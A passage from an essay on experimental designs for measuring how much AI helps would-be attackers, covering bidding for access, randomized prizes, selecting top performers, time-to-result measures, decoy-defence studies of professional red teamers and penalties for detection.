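To learn whether a safeguard works without waiting for real attacks, developers need trials in which people behave more like attackers. Economists have worked out how to let participants bid for a treatment and randomly vary the rewards for success. Security researchers have paid professional hackers to attack defended networks. These methods relax one or two rules of a cooperative trial at a time, and usually require more people, time or money.

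### Bidding for access to AI

In an ordinary trial, researchers don't know which participants would put real work into using AI. Chassang and colleagues propose to find out by letting participants bid for access. Each participant names the most they would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. Anyone who bid at least that much gets access at the drawn price, even if they bid more. Everyone else joins the control group and pays nothing.

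Participants do best by bidding exactly what access is worth to them. Someone who values it at $30 may have to pay $35 if they bid $40, and if they bid $20, they miss out when the price is $25. Because the price is random, people who made the same bid end up in both arms, and researchers can compare them.

In the earlier example of unseen effort, AI added 30 percentage points for the one person in five who thought using it properly was worth the effort and nothing for the rest, so the average gain in an ordinary trial was only 6 points. In a bidding trial, people who expect to use the tool properly would bid more than zero, and the others would bid zero. The researchers would find a gain of 30 points among those who bid more than zero and no gain among the others, as long as the price is sometimes zero so that some people who bid zero also get access.

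Bidding may also draw in people who would otherwise refuse to join a trial, because it lets those who care about the treatment improve their chances of getting it. Chassang and colleagues note that refusals of random assignment can approach 50% in medicine. AI researchers already have this problem. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of programmers that METR began in August 2025. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Becker and colleagues think the refusals make AI look less useful than it is. The missing programmers may also be the ones most like an attacker whose way of working depends on AI. Bidding would bring back only some of them, since even the highest bidder has to accept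 some risk of ending up without AI.

When a chatbot is easy to get, researchers can also use the bids to identify which members of the control group want AI most, and watch those people most closely for cheating.

Bidding divides people unevenly between those with AI and those without, which makes the estimate less precise. If every price from $0 to $50 is equally likely, 80% of those who bid $40 get access. A hundred such people split into 80 with AI and 20 without, which gives an estimate no more precise than 64 people split evenly. Researchers can reduce this loss by using the bids for only one participant in five, chosen at random, and tossing a coin for the rest. A $40 bidder then has a 56% chance of access and a $10 bidder a 44% chance. But because each bid has only a one in five chance of being used, people have less reason to think carefully about it.

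Bids can also measure wealth instead of motivation, since a student with little money may bid low and still work hard. Chassang and colleagues suggest that people could instead show how much they want the treatment by waiting for it or doing a tedious task. This seems to suit attackers better, because their patience matters so much. A more basic problem is that nobody will pay much in a trial for a chatbot they can use at home for free, so bidding makes most sense for models the public can't get, such as unreleased ones or versions without safeguards.

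### Prizes that vary at random

Participants may also bid high because they expect AI to help even if they put in little effort. To distinguish them from participants who plan to use AI thoroughly, Chassang and colleagues would ask for a separate bid at each of several prize amounts for success. For example, a participant might think casual use of AI would add 5 percentage points to their chance of success and thorough use another 25, but need $50 to make up for the extra work.

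| Prize for success | $100 | $200 | $300 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay for AI | $5 | $10 | $40 | $70 |

For prizes up to $200, each extra $100 raises the participant's bid by $5, because they plan only casual use. Above $200, each extra $100 raises it by $30. The slope changes at the prize where they would start making an effort, and the slopes below and above that point show how much they expect from AI without and with effort.

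The researchers then draw a prize and a price at random for each person. They can compare people with AI who drew a $400 prize with those who drew no prize, looking only at people whose bids indicate that $400 would make them work. Those who drew no prize have no financial reason to try, much like volunteers on a flat hourly wage.

That comparison shows how much effort improves results for people with AI. Effort also helps people without AI, so a misuse trial has to vary the prize in both arms. The simplest version has four groups, shown here with invented success rates.

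| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low prize | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| High prize | 9% | 20% | 11 points |
| Gain from the higher prize | 4 points | 12 points | 8 points |

A trial with only the low prize would show an uplift of 3 points. An analyst who also knew that a high prize adds 4 points without AI might predict that motivated people with AI would succeed 5 + 3 + 4 = 12% of the time. They succeed 20% of the time, because extra effort raises success more for people who have AI. The 8-point difference is the interaction between AI and effort. If the motivated control group had reached 17% instead of 9%, uplift would have been 3 points at both prizes, and the low-prize trial would have been a good guide to uplift among motivated people.

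Measuring an interaction takes a much larger trial. AI's main effect is its average effect across the two prizes:

main effect = ½ × [(8 − 5) + (20 − 9)] = 7 points

interaction = (20 − 9) − (8 − 5) = 8 points

Both formulas combine the same four success rates. If each group has n people and the outcome has variance σ² in every group, each rate has variance σ²/n. For the interaction, the four variances add up to 4σ²/n. The main effect halves the total, which divides the variance by four, to σ²/n. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

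For the numbers in the table, a trial needs about 580 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, and about 1,800 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction. Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so at that rate the larger trial would cost about $22 million. A developer who only wants to know the uplift for motivated people can drop the low prize, but the trial then won't show how much effort mattered. About 310 people would be enough to detect the effect at the high prize, compared with about 2,100 at the low prize, because the effect at the high prize is so much larger.

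Supervised sessions on the researchers' own computers make it harder for the control group to cheat to win a large prize, but they again restrict participants to fixed hours, a limit that attackers don't have.

### Finding the best performers

If the main worry is the most capable attackers, researchers can select for capable participants. They might give 500 volunteers a short test and randomly assign only the top 50 to the two arms. The selection has to come before the random assignment, as the qualification phase does in opioid studies, or the arms will not be comparable.

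A short test only partly predicts how well people will do on a long task. On a bell curve, the top tenth of scorers average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the test and the task is 0.6, they will average only about 1.05 standard deviations above the mean on the task, partly because some of them were lucky on the day of the test. A longer test on similar material would select participants more accurately, but it would also teach them some of what they need for the task.

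Researchers also have to decide whether to select participants for skill at the task or skill with AI, since the two can affect uplift in opposite directions. An attacker could have either skill, so it helps to test both groups and report the results for each.

Researchers who don't screen participants can still report each arm's 90th percentile, the score that only one person in ten beats, as well as its average. If scores follow a bell curve, estimating the 90th percentile as precisely as the average takes about three times as many people, and estimating the 99th takes about 14 times as many. In an arm of 77 people, the 99th percentile depends on little more than one person's result.

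The best of n needs similar care, because the best score in a larger group tends to be higher by chance alone. If 100 people have AI, 50 don't, and AI makes no difference, the best person with AI will still score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average than the best person without it. Researchers can avoid this by fixing n in advance, drawing many random groups of that size (say 10) from each arm, and averaging the groups' best scores. This uses everyone's results and treats both arms alike, though it can't reveal a talent that nobody in the sample has.

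### Free choice of route, tools and partners

Researchers can give participants a goal and let them choose how to reach it. In the earlier example with two routes, this design would measure the attacker's real gain of 5 percentage points, whereas trials of the separate routes measured 0 and 13. The control group needs the same freedom to choose its route and to use any tool except AI. Otherwise, the measured benefit of AI will include the benefit of having a choice.

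Giving participants more freedom makes the results harder to measure. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that one big challenge in a cybersecurity study was whether the environments given to stand-in attackers were realistic enough. But more realism tends to mean less control. Guarino, Kelle and colleagues (2025) describe this conflict in *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*, which draws on five studies of hackers. They wanted an open, realistic network, but they had to guide participants towards particular tasks to collect the data they needed in the time available. One compromise is to fix the goal, such as obtaining a certain file, and record which route each person takes.

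When participants work with partners, the unit of analysis is the team, because its members succeed or fail together. A trial with 120 people in teams of four has only 30 results. Detecting a rise in team success from 20% to 50% would take about 72 teams, or nearly 290 people. Teams should form before the researchers assign them to an arm. If people with AI could choose partners afterwards, they might choose different ones, and the trial could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of better partners. But some attackers use AI in place of a partner. To study that, researchers would let each person decide after assignment whether to share the prize with someone else.

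### Time to reach a result

Researchers can measure how long people take to reach a given result instead of counting who finishes by a deadline. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study, published in November, in which everyone tried to make the same AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

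The task in METR's pilot has nothing to do with misuse, but its measure, a program's running time, would suit a misuse trial. Running time can improve gradually, so every participant contributes information even if nobody reaches a distant goal. By contrast, Active Site's main result depended on nine successes. Nobody in METR's pilot had to work without AI, which avoids the refusals that affected the study of programmers. The pilot therefore measures what a new model adds for someone who already has an old one, and can't show how much either model adds compared with no AI.

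The figure of 1.8 applies to one task and one level of performance. If people with the older model soon stop improving while people with the newer one keep going, the speed-up will be larger for harder targets, and people with the older model will never reach some of them. Active working time is also only one of the resources an attacker uses. An agent may run all night while its user sleeps, which uses money and days but no working hours. Becker and colleagues found that even working hours were hard to record when programmers ran several agents at once.

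An eight-hour limit is still a deadline, whereas in a fully open-ended trial people would continue until they succeeded or gave up. Paying someone to work 20 hours a week for six months would cost about $14,600 at the desk-based biology study's lower rate of $28 an hour. Researchers should count people who give up as unsuccessful rather than drop them from the results, since attackers give up too. They should also record why people leave, because a student who leaves for exams is not much like an attacker who quits out of discouragement.

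During a long trial, people also get better at using AI. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that two questions often get mixed up: how well people use AI for a task now, and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, with much more practice. A six-month trial begins to answer the second question, provided the researchers keep the same model available throughout. If they let participants switch to newer models, as attackers would, they measure the combined effect of practice and better models.

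### Professional hackers and decoys

Attackers face opponents who also make choices. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest experiment to test a defence against professionals. More than 130 professional red teamers spent two days working alone, each on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. They could request software in advance, and everyone received everything that anyone had requested. They signed an agreement not to reveal what they had seen, even to other participants.

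The study had the same four-group structure as the prize example. The researchers added 50 decoys for about half of the participants. The decoys looked like real machines in a scan, but nobody could break into them. They also told some people in each half that there might be deception on the network. On the second day, the researchers changed every group's conditions to see whether the effects lasted.

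In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed a full day's attack by 123 of the participants. The table gives the average number of successful break-ins each person reported.

| | Not told about deception | Told about deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 50 decoys | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Decoys reduced the reported successes by about two-thirds overall. In the groups with decoys, more than half of the commands that named a particular machine named a decoy. The warning did not help people avoid the decoys, and participants who had heard it aimed one common attack tool at twice as many decoys as those who had not. One warned participant said that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot". Another, whose network had no decoys, blamed deception for a wasted day.

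The evidence about decoys is stronger than the evidence about the warning, which barely changed reported successes once decoys were present. Still, some of the decoy results are less firm than the paper's conclusions imply. Thirteen people copied valuable files without decoys present, compared with six with decoys. The paper's discussion calls this difference significant, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also made many comparisons and, for lack of space, left out those that found no effect. Where possible, they gave everyone in a session the same conditions, so differences between sessions could look like effects of the decoys.

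Participants decided what was worth reporting, because the researchers thought a fixed target would change how participants behaved. This freedom is realistic, but it makes the main measure of success depend partly on how much people chose to write down. Thirteen percent sent no messages during the attack. The time was also short, since over half of participants said a typical job takes a week or more.

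*The Moonraker Study*, a smaller experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, instead asked people to steal specific information from a virtual network. It found that deception on the machines themselves prevented participants from finishing. Both studies found that a defence can greatly reduce what skilled people achieve, an effect missing from RAND's trial because its practice systems were undefended.

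Neither experiment tested AI, so they don't show how a defence changes uplift. AI might help people recognise decoys, or it might lead them to attack every target they find and get caught sooner. To find out, researchers would have to assign both AI and the defence at random. They would again be measuring an interaction, which takes about four times as many participants as measuring a main effect of the same size.

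Decoys also can't respond to attackers, and the Tularosa study had no human defenders, who would have changed their tactics when they noticed an intruder. Human defenders make a trial more realistic but harder to repeat, because their skill varies widely. Each can also oppose only a few attackers at a time. In a trial of AI safeguards, the developer would be the defender and could fix weaknesses and ban accounts during the study, as in the red-team test that Clymer and colleagues propose.

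### Two days inside a simulated company

The GAMBiT experiments gave attackers more time. Participants spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network at their own pace. The researchers gave them a file of objectives and recorded their keystrokes, notes and network traffic. The experiments belong to an IARPA programme that looks for ways to use attackers' mental biases against them. IARPA is a research agency of the American intelligence services. The three experiments ran between July 2024 and March 2025, and the published data cover 19 or 20 skilled attackers in each.

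In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 people from the second and third experiments, after leaving out 31 others with incomplete data. The researchers identified 1,964 uses of attack techniques, of which 71% were reconnaissance, or looking around the network. Only three people showed signs of getting data out of it. A trial on this network that counted only completed thefts would have had almost no successes to compare, even with professionals who had 16 hours, so researchers need to measure progress through the earlier stages too. The true number of thefts may have been higher, because the data came from intrusion-detection software and the stealthiest attackers set off the fewest alerts.

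The participants varied widely in how active they were. Kim and colleagues estimate that someone one standard deviation above the average used about eight times as many techniques as someone one standard deviation below it. With that much variation, a comparison of two groups of about 16 can detect only a very large effect.

The experimental treatment, a set of "triggers" in the third experiment, had no significant effect. Kim and colleagues rightly urge caution because the sample was small. The people with and without the triggers also took part in separate experiments, so other differences between the two events could have hidden an effect or looked like one. In addition, the statistical test compared only the total number of techniques people used, so it could not have detected a change in which techniques they chose if the number stayed the same.

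Kim and colleagues report that psychological traits, such as a tendency to think before answering, predicted which techniques people used, but expertise did not. If so, researchers who recruit stand-ins for attackers should match them to real attackers on temperament as well as skill. However, the numbers of techniques varied about 3.6 times as much as the statistical model allows for. Kim and colleagues say this makes their tests more cautious, but it normally makes tests less cautious. After a standard rough correction, none of the 12 links they highlight between a trait and a single technique remains significant.

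### Penalties for being detected

Every participant in the Tularosa study who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. On average, the first alarm came after 21 minutes for people who had not heard about the deception and after 12 minutes for those who had. A defender who removed each intruder at the first alarm would have stopped them all. But the instructions only hinted that participants should be stealthy, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for them. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that attackers who faced real consequences would behave differently.

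Researchers can penalize participants for setting off alarms. In *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021), participants played hackers who tried to steal files from a network of 40 systems, and they received a penalty for attacking a decoy. Taking volunteers' own money would be unfair, but researchers can give them a sum at the start and take some of it back, as in the school experiment with dollar bills.

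A penalty for being detected matters because it changes which methods people use. For example, a participant might choose between a fast method and a careful one where, for each method, triggering an alarm is independent of technical success.

| | Success if alarms don't matter | Chance of an alarm | Success if an alarm ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Careful method, without AI | 25% | 10% | 22.5% |
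| Careful method, with AI | 35% | 10% | 31.5% |

In this example, AI helps only with the careful method. If alarms have no consequences, everyone chooses the fast method, 40% succeed in both arms, and the trial shows no uplift. If an alarm ends the attempt, everyone chooses the careful method and AI raises the success rate by 9 percentage points. Researchers could not get this result by running the first trial and adjusting for detection afterwards, because nobody in it would have used the careful method.

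Researchers have to guess how large to make the penalty, as they do with the prize. Participants will ignore a penalty that is too small and take no risks if it is too large. Researchers can vary its size at random and see whether the estimate of uplift changes much. The design imitates attackers who lose their access when someone notices them better than it imitates attackers who fear arrest.

### Malice, hazards and typical attackers

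One objection to all these designs is that a prize doesn't make anyone malicious. A person who wants to win $5,000 may not spend years on a plan, accept the risk of dying or enjoy the thought of causing harm. Even professional red teamers are an uncertain substitute for criminal hackers, since Ferguson-Walter and colleagues say that nobody has documented well how the two groups' behaviour differs.

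An uplift trial needs to reproduce the effort and choices that follow from an attacker's motives, not the motives themselves. Researchers can check how much these depend on the stakes by varying the prize. If uplift is 3 points with a prize of $100, 11 points with $1,000 and 11 points with $5,000, stronger motivation probably wouldn't change it much more within the time allowed. If uplift is still rising at $5,000, the trial has not reached the level of a determined attacker. This check covers effort better than it covers persistence over years or willingness to take risks, which no short trial can reproduce.

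A more serious objection is that the studies themselves could be dangerous. A trial that pays people to find the best route to a harmful goal may teach them something dangerous or produce a new method. In cybersecurity, researchers can limit the danger with simulated networks, vetted professionals and confidentiality agreements. The Tularosa study also kept its attack computers off the internet. In biology, a good idea is dangerous even if the laboratory is secure, because participants still know it when they leave. Some designs are less hazardous than others. Offering higher prizes and longer sessions on a harmless task reveals little that an ordinary trial wouldn't, while letting participants choose their route rewards them for inventing new methods. For biological tasks, it makes sense to vary the prize and the time but keep the task fixed and harmless, and to accept that the result won't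 provide evidence about other routes.

Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often leave out important details of their methods for safety reasons. The more closely a study resembles an attack, the more detail it will have to leave out, and the harder it will be for outsiders to check.

Critics can also fairly say that a study of selected, well-paid experts shows little about the typical attacker. A trial with both low and high prizes can measure uplift for both typical and highly motivated attackers, and an analyst can combine the results. If one attacker in ten resembles the high-prize group in the earlier example and the rest resemble the low-prize group, average uplift is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.8 points. That average suits a common crime such as fraud, while the high-prize group's 11 points matter more for an attack where a single success would be catastrophic.

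### Choosing a design

Few organisations could afford to use every design at once, and if a trial changed everything, researchers could not tell which change mattered. The best choice depends on which assumption is most doubtful for the attack being studied. For a laboratory task that takes months, effort and time are likely to matter most. For an attack on a computer network, where an AI agent can do much of the work, defenders and the consequences of being detected probably matter more.

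| Design | Assumption it repairs | Main cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding for access | Everyone with AI puts the same work into using it | Uneven arms, so more people | People who bid low because they are poor or can get AI elsewhere |
| Prizes that vary at random | Effort does not depend on the stakes | About four times the sample to detect an interaction | Motives that money can't reproduce |
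| Screening and reporting of top results | The average participant stands for the attackers who matter | Many volunteers to test, or imprecise estimates | How many people attempt an attack |
| Free choice of route, tools and partners | Researchers assign the task and the tools | Results that are harder to compare, and fewer independent ones | Illegal routes and partners |
| Open-ended time | Time is fixed | Months of wages, with models changing meanwhile | Attackers who persist for years |
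| Defenders who respond | The safeguard does not change | Skilled defenders, who vary in ability | Defences that the trial didn't include |
| Penalties for detection | Being seen costs nothing | An extra condition to vary, because the right penalty is unknown | Fear of prison |
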